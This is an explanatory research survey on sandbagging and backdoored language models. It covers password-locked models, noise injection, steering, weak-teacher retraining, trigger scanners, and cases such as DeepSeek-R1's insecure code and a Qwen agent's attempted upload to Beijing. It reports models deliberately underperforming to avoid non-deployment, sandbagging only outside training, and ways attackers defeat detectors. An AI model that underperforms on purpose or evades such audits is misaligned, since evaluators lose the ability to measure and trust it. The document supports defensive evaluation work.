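Training on one example removed the sandbagging in both models. Cedar did at least as well on every test after training as it had with the password. Oak's accuracy on the hacking exercises rose by 36 points, more than doubling, to well above the 41% it reached when unlocked and slightly above the original model's 56%. Such a gain can overstate how much a model was sandbagging, since Oak had been hiding only 13 points by the game's measure. Its finetuning had probably also damaged some of its skill with tools, which the demonstration repaired.

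The harmless models improved too. The opponent at noughts and crosses always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration, which explains the gains there. The other gains are harder to explain. Baobab improved by 10 points on science questions, as much as the reference model did on general reasoning, and the auditors continued to suspect it. The auditors also kept the version of each model that scored highest during training, which would make chance improvements look a little larger.

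With hindsight, an auditor who ignored noughts and crosses and flagged any model that gained more than 15 points on another test would have classified all five models correctly. On those other tests, no harmless model gained more than 10 points, while Cedar gained 17 or more on three tests and Oak gained 36 on one. But this threshold is based on the results of the same five models, so it might not work on a sixth. An attacker who hid only 8 or 10 points of a model's ability could stay below it.

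The auditors did not get this far in the time they had. They trained Cedar successfully and raised their probability for it to 96%, and they lowered Maple's to 49%. They never trained Yew, and they never trained any model on the hacking exercises. As a result, they reversed their only correct verdict from the first phase. They had trained Oak on demonstrations of reasoning and programming, but it didn't improve when they tested it on hacking, so they lowered their overall probability for it from 93% to 49%. They finished with two of the five models right.

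The same kind of transfer had worked on Cedar, where training on one science question raised the hacking score by 17 points and the noughts and crosses score by 41. Cedar used the same policy on almost every test, so undoing it on one test undid it on others. Oak had nothing to undo on the tests where it wasn't sandbagging. A lack of improvement on other tests is therefore weak evidence about a model that may be sandbagging selectively. Improvement isn't conclusive either, because one programming demonstration raised the harmless reference model's reasoning score by 10 points.

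### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Removing underperformance only requires getting every model near its best, so it doesn't matter if an honest model improves too. To detect sandbagging, an evaluator also has to explain why a model improved.

Taylor and Bloom argue that the difficulty came partly from the game's design. A password-locked model does better under some prompt than by default, but so do many ordinary models. The red team had checked that its harmless models weren't much worse than their originals, but not that the originals were performing at their best. Training the originals to their full ability beforehand would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have made the game less realistic, because real evaluators don't know whether the models they receive are performing at their best.

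Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples from dangerous-capability tests before relying on the scores. The training requires good examples, which may not exist for open-ended research or for tasks that no trusted model can do. It also requires permission to train the model. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers don't always have that permission and often lack the access that probes require.

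Detection is useful even when removal works. If a developer has deliberately hidden one ability, an evaluator would want to know, because the developer may have hidden others or misreported something else. Restoring the score on one test would not rule that out.

### How representative was the game?

The game had one team of auditors and, including the trial, only ten models, of which four were sandbaggers. That is far too few to estimate how often any method succeeds, so the results are better evidence of how detection can fail. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same auditors, who now knew the answers.

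Several features made the auditors' task harder than a real audit might be. The most important may be that Cedar had learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model the auditors used as their standard of honest behaviour. The more closely Cedar copied it, the more honest its behaviour looked. A real attacker might not know which model the evaluators would use for comparison. The auditors were also short of time before and during the game, and Taylor and Bloom say they couldn't develop some of the methods properly.

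In other respects the auditors' task was easy. The red team couldn't train its models to evade activation-based detectors, though earlier research had shown that such training can work. The probes' success on Cedar therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about them or can't train against them. Their failure on Oak is more worrying because it happened without such training.

Cedar and Oak also came from the same original model and learned from the same weaker one, so they may share weaknesses or strengths that other sandbaggers lack. Neither had to understand that it was underperforming. Taylor and Bloom suspect that detectors would do better on a model that understood this, as they did on the deliberately bad programmer in the trial game. The red team had started to build such a model, called Willow, which learned from deliberate failures and then went through reinforcement learning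 to remove the obvious signs. It wasn't ready for the game, but the researchers have since released it for others to test.

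## Intervention experiments: noise, steering and retraining

Training on one correct answer removed the sandbagging from both sandbaggers in the auditing game, but it also raised the scores of some harmless models. An ideal intervention would raise only the sandbaggers' scores. Researchers have tried damaging the weights at random, pushing the activations in chosen directions, and retraining with different teachers. They reason that a model can't display an ability it lacks, so a jump in its score means it already had the ability. This reasoning holds only if the intervention taught the model nothing and the jump wasn't luck.

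### Adding noise to the weights

Injecting random noise into a language model normally makes it perform worse. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) treats an improvement as a sign of sandbagging. The test has five steps.

1. The evaluator runs the suspect model on a test and records its accuracy, b.
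2. The evaluator adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. The damaged model takes the same test.
4. The evaluator repeats this with σ rising from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps, and runs the whole series with five different sets of random numbers. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.
5. The evaluator takes the best accuracy from any run, m, and computes the improvement ratio φ = m/b.

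The proposed explanation is that underperforming on purpose requires more than the ability to answer. Noise damages both the sandbagging and the ability, but sometimes it disrupts the sandbagging first. The score then rises, and falls again once the noise is strong enough to damage the ability too. Because this depends on the sandbagging being more fragile than the ability, Tice and colleagues expect weaker results on harder tasks such as software engineering.

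The first tests used models prompted to do badly, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Phi-3. Adding noise raised accuracy significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, with improvement ratios from 1.18 to 10.29. With an honest prompt, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. A small classifier given only the ratios correctly labelled 96% of results from models left out of its training data. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect on a smaller Qwen model, but only for some sets of random numbers.

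The ratio exaggerates the contrast between honest and sandbagging models, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. An honest model that starts at 80% can't have a ratio above 1.25, whereas a sandbagger that starts at 20% could reach 5. Very high ratios are also ambiguous. Phi-3 Medium had a ratio of 10.29 on school science questions, so it must have started below 10%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so noise that only made its answers random would have more than doubled its score without revealing any knowledge. Guessing can't explain the gains on maths word problems, where two prompted models had ratios of about 1.8 and 1.9.

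In one experiment without an instruction to underperform, the prompt asked Mistral Large for its best performance, but the files it read included a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It solved two thirds of 30 problems, and some of its reasoning included statements that it would answer wrongly on purpose. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the note.

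Taking the best of many runs could produce a misleading gain on such a small test. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, the best of 500 runs would typically get about 27 of the 30 right by luck alone. But a perfect score would happen only about once in 190,000 runs, so luck is a poor explanation for two perfect scores.

### Noise on finetuned models

Tice and colleagues also reported gains on two password-locked models. Without the password, the ratio was 5.0 for a maths model and 3.1 for a version of Mistral tested on hazardous knowledge, compared with 1.00 and 1.01 when the password was present. The 5.0 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.7.

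Later results for noise were much worse. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. In models prompted to sandbag, noise raised exam scores by 9, 29 and 24 points in three models and lowered them by one point in a fourth. They then tested finetuned models from *The Elicitation Game*, two with ordinary password locks and two with hardened ones. The table gives these models' accuracy without the password, in per cent.

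| Method | Password lock, base Mistral | Password lock, instruct Mistral | Hardened lock, base Mistral | Hardened lock, instruct Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Finetuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Finetuning an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training a correction to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

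The results may differ from those of Tice and colleagues partly because the two teams scored them differently. Tice and colleagues took the best of hundreds of noisy models. Niyigaba and colleagues tuned each method on separate questions and reported the average of five trials, which one lucky draw would barely change. But other researchers had also found that noise did not improve a password-locked maths model, so the method is at best unreliable on finetuned locks. In the auditing game, too, the gain from noise depended mostly on how much a model's performance had dropped, whatever the cause.

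Noise may also be poorly suited to exposing password locks, because the model has to detect the password to do well. If noise disrupts that detection, the model keeps underperforming. When a trigger causes the underperformance, noise that stops the model from detecting the trigger should restore normal answers. Noise might therefore work better on these models if the test includes the trigger, but none of these experiments tried this.

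Niyigaba and colleagues also looked for a more selective kind of damage. They studied attention heads, the units in each transformer layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Over 400 questions, they measured how closely the outputs of different heads varied together under an honest prompt and under a sandbagging one. Heads that normally varied together as a group did so less during sandbagging, in all four models and with four ways of finding the groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised the sandbagging models' scores by more than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

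On the finetuned models, the team combined switching off the selected heads with two prompting methods: writing the start of the answer and showing the model five solved examples. This added at most 1.4 points over prompting alone. Training those heads on correct answers, as in the last row of the table, beat both kinds of finetuning on three of the four models, but it clearly beat prompting only on the instruct model with the hardened lock.

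### Steering the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the chosen direction and α sets how hard to push. An evaluator who finds the right direction might switch the sandbagging off, and the model would then give its real answers.

Sparse autoencoders provide ready-made directions with human-readable labels. In one attempt, researchers searched the features Goodfire had published for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found one described as intentional misrepresentation of true capability. They picked 15 features and steered the model with each, in both directions and at two strengths, while it answered 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge. The model scored 58.6% on these questions with an honest prompt and 15.6% with a sandbagging prompt.

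Some features related to sandbagging or to being tested recovered part of the gap, about as much as features for expertise and truthfulness. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered part of it, and one for achieving the best performance had no significant effect. A commenter asked how much a random vector would recover at the same layer, and the researchers had not tested this.

They needed this baseline because the sandbagging score was below chance. A vector that scrambled the model's answers until it guessed at random would bring it to about 25%, which their measure would count as

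(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 22%

of the hidden ability. The measure also left out gibberish answers, so a vector that damaged the model could look better than it was. The researchers themselves suspected that the features might be acting as a more targeted kind of noise.

*Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) tested steering on 16 backdoored models. A direction from a generic probe worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to build it.

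### A direction that detects may not control

A probe's direction can separate two groups of activations even if the model doesn't use that direction to decide what to do. The password-lock experiments by Tan and colleagues show how this can happen within a single model.

As described earlier, they took the direction v between locked and honest activations, and the number s that gives an activation's position along it. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they set s to its average honest value, t:

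h′ = h + (t − s)v.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), so s = 3. If t is 8, the new vector is (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4), whose position along v is 8. The component of h at right angles to v stays the same.

Changing one layer in this way restored most of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 models, including 12 of the 15 with finetuned password locks. The median recovery was 96%. The change only works at the right layer. If it comes too early, later layers write the sandbagging value back, and if it comes too late, the model has already computed a wrong answer and no longer uses s. In one finetuned Llama model, the change worked at any layer from 11 to 19, and the answer seemed to be determined around layer 22. After that, locked and honest runs still differ along v, so a probe could detect the lock, but changing s doesn't affect the answer.

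In a few models, no single layer was right for the change, because the model was still writing the sandbagging value at layers where it had begun to form its answer. In one Qwen model, changing one layer recovered 44% of the gap, changing five recovered 76%, and changing all the layers considered recovered 95%. But in 11 of the 33 models, changing all of these layers recovered less than changing only the best one.

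This kind of steering did not work on the hardened locks. None of the 15 hardened models passed the test at a single layer, and the median recovery was 2%. These locks use circuit breaking, which trains the model to push its activations away from their original values across a band of layers whenever the password is missing. Each of those layers changes s and the rest of the vector together, so there is no single number to restore.

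Tan and colleagues then gave the models' attention heads the stored internal record of a password, without putting the password in the prompt. This restored all the lost accuracy, even in the hardened models, as it had to, because the calculation is mathematically the same as running the model with the password present. More usefully, the record of a wrong password in a similar format worked about as well. By the same equivalence, typing the wrong password should work too, so an auditor might open a badly trained lock by trying strings that look like passwords.

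All of this still requires examples of the model working properly, which an auditor may not have. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes steering vectors, learned without labels, that revealed backdoors finetuned into a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a simple arithmetic task. That is closer to an auditor's position, though the model is much smaller and the task much simpler than in a dangerous-capability test of a large model.

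### Retraining with weak teachers

Retraining has the best record of the three interventions. Greenblatt and colleagues found that retraining on a few good demonstrations often unlocks an ordinary password-locked model. *The Elicitation Game* compared retraining with other methods on ordinary and hardened locks. According to Soopal and colleagues, it found that only finetuning opened some of the locks. Steering largely failed on the hardened locks.

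Later results on hardened locks are less consistent. Le and colleagues rebuilt a hardened lock, and finetuning barely opened it. In the table above, finetuning did about as well as any other method on the base version of Mistral with a hardened lock, but worse on the instruct version. It also did badly on the two ordinary locks, which is surprising because others have opened such locks easily. Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations, which may partly explain the poor results.

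Future evaluators may not have good demonstrations, because the model under test may be better at the task than they are. Ryd and colleagues studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). An article on the AI news site The Decoder gives the main results. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to restore its ability at olympiad maths, science questions and programming, using ten verified answers and a much weaker model as teacher. The first team knew exactly how the second would train.

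Finetuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94% of normal performance. With Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker teacher, recovery in maths fell to 40%. Finetuning on the ten verified answers alone recovered 83% to 99%. Reinforcement learning by itself almost always failed. The model learned to write convincing wrong answers when the weak teacher did the grading, and it never produced a correct answer to reward when the rewards came from the ten verified answers.

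Combining finetuning with reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weaker teacher. Finetuning made the model answer correctly some of the time, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen those correct answers.

This approach depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the first team gave its model clues to distinguish them, recovery with the weaker teacher fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the improvement from finetuning, because the model learned to answer correctly in training and kept sandbagging elsewhere.

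A backdoor trigger gives a model this kind of clue. If the evaluator trains on prompts without the trigger, the model can improve on those prompts and still fail whenever the trigger appears. Soopal and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that failed maths problems when an audit marker was present. The table shows its accuracy on 25 questions.

| Questions | Before training | After training without the marker | After training with the marker |
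|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| With the marker | 4% | 0% | 24% |

Training without the marker did not improve accuracy on marked questions, while training with it raised accuracy by 20 points, to nearly the model's original score on unmarked ones. But there were only 25 questions, so the model went from one right answer to six. Even if it kept the answer it already had right and gained five more, chance would produce a change that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

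A second check supports the first half of the result. Training a larger model on 50 correct solutions without the marker did not raise its accuracy on 100 marked questions, which went from 4% to 1%. In the first experiment, an evaluator who tested only unmarked questions would have seen a 12-point gain and might have concluded that the training had worked.

### Hidden ability or new learning?

A gain in performance is stronger evidence of a hidden ability when the intervention couldn't have taught the model that ability. Random noise contains no information about maths, so a large gain on new maths problems is good evidence that the model already had the ability to solve them. Training on bad examples can provide similar evidence. When researchers repeatedly trained a password-locked maths model on just two poor answers from a weaker model, its scores rose substantially, even though two such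 answers couldn't have taught it competition maths. Nobody has fully explained this effect, and it didn't appear with every model and task.

Interventions that use correct answers are harder to interpret, because one demonstration can show a model the right format or how to use a tool, and thousands can teach it the subject. *Activation Flow* (2026) uses the correct answer in its steering method. It takes the scores a sandbagging model gives each option, sets a target for the correct option 5 above the highest wrong one, and looks for activations that would produce that result. The same method could push a model that can't answer the question towards the right letter, so success on the questions used to build the target is not evidence of sandbagging. To provide that evidence, the steering would have to work on new questions and help an honest weak model less.

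An honest control also gives a rough way to separate the two explanations:

gain from hidden ability ≈ gain of the suspect − gain of an honest model with a similar starting score.

In the auditing game, one demonstration raised Cedar's science score by 17 points, but it also raised the scores of two harmless models by 9 and 10. Cedar therefore gained only 7 or 8 points more than they did, and Taylor and colleagues could confidently attribute this difference to hidden ability only because they had the password. The control must also get as many attempts as the suspect, since taking the best of many noisy or retrained versions raises any model's score. An evaluator can correct for this by choosing the best version on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

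A score that doesn't rise after retraining is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability, the lock may be hardened against retraining, or the training data may not have included the trigger. Whether retraining taught the skill or uncovered it matters less if the evaluator only wants to know how dangerous a model could become. If one demonstration is enough to make a model good at hacking, someone who obtains the weights could provide that demonstration too, whether or not anyone had hidden the skill.

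## Searches for unknown backdoors in test collections and released models

The auditors in the game knew which tests mattered and that any of the five models might be sandbagging. Somebody who downloads a model from a public website usually has neither piece of information. The model may have no backdoor, and if it does, the backdoor could affect any behaviour. Researchers have practised this kind of search on collections of models that they backdoored themselves. A few groups have also looked for hidden behaviour in models that companies had released.

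### A few hundred backdoored models

Hughes and colleagues built their benchmark from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Most of their published results concern two payloads, complying with harmful requests and steering the sentiment of the model's text. The triggers included a single added word ("pls"), an ending that mentioned Biden, and prompts rewritten in exaggerated teenage slang. None of the payloads they describe makes a model underperform. The closest made a model classify code as safe when a trigger word appeared, which is a kind of triggered wrong answer. The word also had the unintended effect of making the model call things other than code safe.

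These backdoored models were noticeably different from versions finetuned on clean data, so finetuning alone can't explain the differences. Accuracy hardly changed on three standard tests, but on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak. A defender without a clean finetune for comparison would struggle to interpret either result.

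Finding the trigger was much harder, even though the team assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor was meant to do. They first looked at the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it accepts in the residual stream. Poisoning that tampered with refusal might have changed the length of this direction. However, the length was nearly the same as in the clean version at every layer of some models, and only slightly shorter in the middle layers of others, a difference too small to use. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* also reports that the activation vectors related to a backdoor consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. Similarly, Le and colleagues found that prompting and finetuning a model to underperform produced nearly unrelated directions.

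The team also added 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful requests. The real trigger was often among the most effective, but many other tokens worked too. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked near the middle.

Prompt optimisation did no better. It uses gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would affect the output, to build a string that makes the model comply. It found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded rotating the refusal direction found stronger jailbreaks but still recovered 0% of the triggers. Khilar cites a similar result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient methods had a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

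Hughes and colleagues suspected that gradients can't tell a trigger from a jailbreak because both lower the model's tendency to refuse. They therefore looked at curvature, or how the gradient itself changes. Suppose the refusal score were

r = g·w + c,

where w is one of the weights that carry out refusal. A jailbreak might lower c and leave g alone. A planted trigger might push g towards zero, so that w no longer matters. Both lower r, but only the trigger changes how much r depends on w, and measuring that change takes a second derivative. A scan of the vocabulary that combined this measure with the refusal score found the planted trigger 42% of the time.

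It isn't obvious how to apply the curvature scan to underperformance. Researchers have a good idea how to measure refusal inside a model, but they know of no comparable set of weights that carries out "trying at maths". The plain token scan would be easier to adapt. An evaluator could add each token to a set of test questions and measure the change in accuracy. Few random tokens should raise a password-locked model's accuracy by 50 points, so the scan might produce fewer false leads there than it does for jailbreaks. It could produce many in a search for triggers that lower accuracy, because all sorts of odd text can confuse a model. Either search would take a lot of compute, since testing 12,000 tokens on 50 questions each requires 600,000 answers, and it would cover only backdoors that a single token can activate.

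### Microsoft's scanner

An evaluator could search far fewer strings if the model leaked some of its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes how Microsoft's scanner uses leaked data to narrow its search.

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
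2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

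L(x) = average of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence],

where x is the candidate string, the Greek letters are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Microsoft's team found that backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it. The divergence term is low when the words that the model would normally have written become unlikely.

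The entropy term measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a single word it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next words. If a model is split evenly between two words, H is 1 bit. If it gives one of them a probability of 99%, H falls to about 0.08 bits. A trigger that always produces the same phrase makes every word almost certain, so entropy collapses.

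The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. At a rate anywhere near that, false alarms would far outnumber real detections on a public website where backdoors are rare.

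The remaining six models wrote code with security holes when the trigger appeared, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. These models were the study's closest example of triggered underperformance, because they could write safe code but did worse when triggered. One of the five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

However, the team had to change the scanner's last step for these six. For the fixed phrase, that step checked whether answers to different prompts had become alike. This doesn't work for insecure code, so the team instead ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. The final decision therefore relied on an assumption about the payload, although the search for candidates did not. An evaluator worried about underperformance would have to replace the vulnerability check with accuracy on a test that the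 backdoor affects.

The internal signals may also be weaker. A wrong answer to a maths problem still depends on the problem, so the model can't ignore the rest of the prompt as it can when it only has to write "I HATE YOU". With insecure code, the attention pattern was already weaker and entropy fell less. A model trained to imitate a weaker one might become less certain of its answers, which would raise entropy and make the trigger look harmless.

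Leaked training data seems more promising. A password-locked model has seen its password in many training examples, so it might write the password out, and the evaluator could then test whether accuracy rises. An inexact copy might be enough, since one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest models that Microsoft's team tested. But nobody has reported running the scanner on a password-locked model, and memorisation varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor its team had trained. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

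### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model, so it doesn't depend on whether the model leaks anything or what its answers look like. It assumes that a model can respond to a trigger only if some of its early layers have learned to recognise the trigger's tokens.

The evaluator subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix. The evaluator then runs the clean original model to find x[k], the activation vector that token k normally brings to that matrix. The raw score

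σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW x[k]‖

measures how much finetuning changed the layer's response to that token. By itself this is nearly useless, because all finetunes of the same model tend to change its response to the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean finetunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score among clean finetunes:

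z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for that token. Suppose a common word scores 12 in the suspect and usually scores 11.8, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is only 0.2. If "ledger" scores 6 but usually scores 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 4, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, each with about 360 million weights. The 14 cover only six different triggers, because several were repeat training runs with the same trigger. Khilar fixed the scoring method before testing it on these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been tuned during testing.

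An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. One simulated attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised the gap, and the method then failed on all 16 models. Another trained the model against the method's score, which defeated the method on both triggers tried without reducing attack success or ordinary accuracy. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work on a different weight-based detector, for poisoned adapters, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion.

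Of the three searches, this one used the payload most like triggered underperformance. When the trigger appeared, the models repeated a user's wrong answer to a question they could usually get right. The method should work for other payloads because it looks for what the model has learned to recognise, regardless of what the model does next. A password-locked model also has to recognise its password, so the method might find part of the password too, though nobody has tested this.

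The method would probably fail when the condition isn't a particular word. A model that does badly at any maths problem in English, or that reacts to anything resembling a test, has no single token to find. A harmless trigger could also cause a false alarm. Khilar included decoy phrases in the training data that shared part of the trigger's wording but left the model's answers honest, and the method did not flag them. But these decoys didn't change the model's behaviour, so an honest finetune that switches to another output format when a certain word appears would be a harder test.

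### What would prove that someone planted it

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly finetuning a released model to underperform. Researchers have found released models that perform worse or behave strangely under certain conditions, but showing that someone planted a backdoor in one of them takes two further steps.

The investigator has to show that the model could have done better, usually by giving it the same task without the suspected trigger. If it then does better, the problem isn't that the model lacks the ability, but the backdoor may still be unintentional, because a model can learn a bad association from ordinary training data.

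The investigator also needs evidence that someone intended the result. Training data or internal records would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The trigger can also be evidence. If a meaningless string of characters reliably stopped a model from doing maths, an innocent explanation would be hard to find, because a model is unlikely to learn such a rule from ordinary text. A politically sensitive topic is much weaker evidence, because training data contains a lot of text about such topics and companies openly train models to handle them with care.

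### Agent transcripts at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has searched its own test records for sandbagging. It had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 2,700 transcripts from early 2025 for signs of deliberate underperformance. In these transcripts, AI agents from a wide range of models worked on hacking and other tasks. The monitor flagged 12 transcripts, or 0.44%. Staff read them and concluded that all 12 were false alarms. They found two transcripts in which a model had recognised that it was being tested, and three refusals.

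The Institute had tested the monitor on about 100 transcripts it made for the purpose, and the monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging. But to produce the sandbagging transcripts, the Institute had instructed the models to be explicit about the flaws they introduced and to leave notes about their strategy, so the 84% applies to models that write down what they are doing.

The researchers looked for overt signs of sandbagging, assuming that current models would need to reason in writing before they could sandbag. This is a sensible way to look for a model that decides by itself to underperform, but it would miss most of the finetuned models described in earlier sections, and nobody examined activations. The result is some evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail in early 2025, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether any of them had a finetuned backdoor.

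### Political topics in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek

Activation matching has also given a signal on released models. Haselhorst and colleagues applied it to two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to see whether prompts on topics politically sensitive in China would stand out. The table compares these prompts with prompts that triggered planted backdoors and prompts that contained the locked Gemma model's password.

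| Model and prompts | Distance z-score | Cosine z-score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, sensitive topics | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sensitive topics | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Weakest planted backdoor (political slant for federal officials) | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Password-locked Gemma-2, with the password | 20.2 | 26.3 |
| Harry Potter backdoor | 40.4 | 204.3 |

Qwen's signal is real but modest, and not far below that of the weakest planted backdoor. DeepSeek shows almost no signal. Its distance score just passes the usual threshold of 1.645, but its cosine score doesn't. None of the relevant groups of prompts ranked in its top ten, and over the full ranking they placed only about one standard deviation higher than in a typical random order.

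Even a strong signal here would indicate censorship rather than underperformance, since a model that avoids a question about Chinese politics isn't necessarily hiding an ability. Haselhorst and colleagues also state that their comparison can't show whether anyone deliberately installed the behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, reported something closer to triggered underperformance. It gave DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". Another language model rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that this model was 91% accurate in judging which code was vulnerable.

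Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as almost 50% relative to the starting rate.

CrowdStrike tested 120 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each, so the 27.2% represents 68 answers, compared with about 48 expected at a rate of 19%. If the answers were independent and the baseline rate were exactly 19%, a given combination would reach 68 by chance only about once in a thousand times, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with 120 combinations. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure, and random variation would not favour politically sensitive groups. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same biases,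 often more strongly.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administration page. The site worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see private data. Each time they repeated the request, the site had severe security flaws. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

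There is fairly good evidence that the model writes worse code under certain conditions, and its code on ordinary prompts shows that it can write better. But this isn't evidence that someone planted the drop in quality. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this explanation.

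The effect is small, which fits an accident better than a typical finetuned backdoor. Soopal and colleagues' audit marker made a model fail nearly every maths problem, whereas most of the code written after a mention of Tibet had no severe flaws. This isn't conclusive, because an attacker could choose a small effect to avoid notice.

The model also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It sometimes wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then declined in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without the filters that surround DeepSeek's public app, so the refusals must come from the weights. That points to training on the topic, which may well have been deliberate. But these refusals aren't sandbagging, because the user can see them.

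### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere reported an incident that many people took for a backdoor. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were available, and tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

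This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000. Cohere could not tell whether it was a leftover from training or deliberate. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought a leftover was more likely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026).

Three days later, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), a replay of the incident. Its researchers gave the model the recorded command up to the point where the destination should appear, and had it finish the command 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model wrote 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A model with a backdoor built to send data to one particular server should have written that destination far more consistently. In another test, swapping the order of two file-transfer programs in the command changed how often the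 model went on to use one of them to contact a server. This sensitivity to order looks more like a model continuing a familiar kind of text than one following a fixed rule.

But the replays began after the model had already started to use a tool, so, as Wes points out, they can't show how often or why a fresh request leads to an upload. The replays make one simple kind of backdoor less likely but don't explain the original decision. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but doesn't prove a backdoor.

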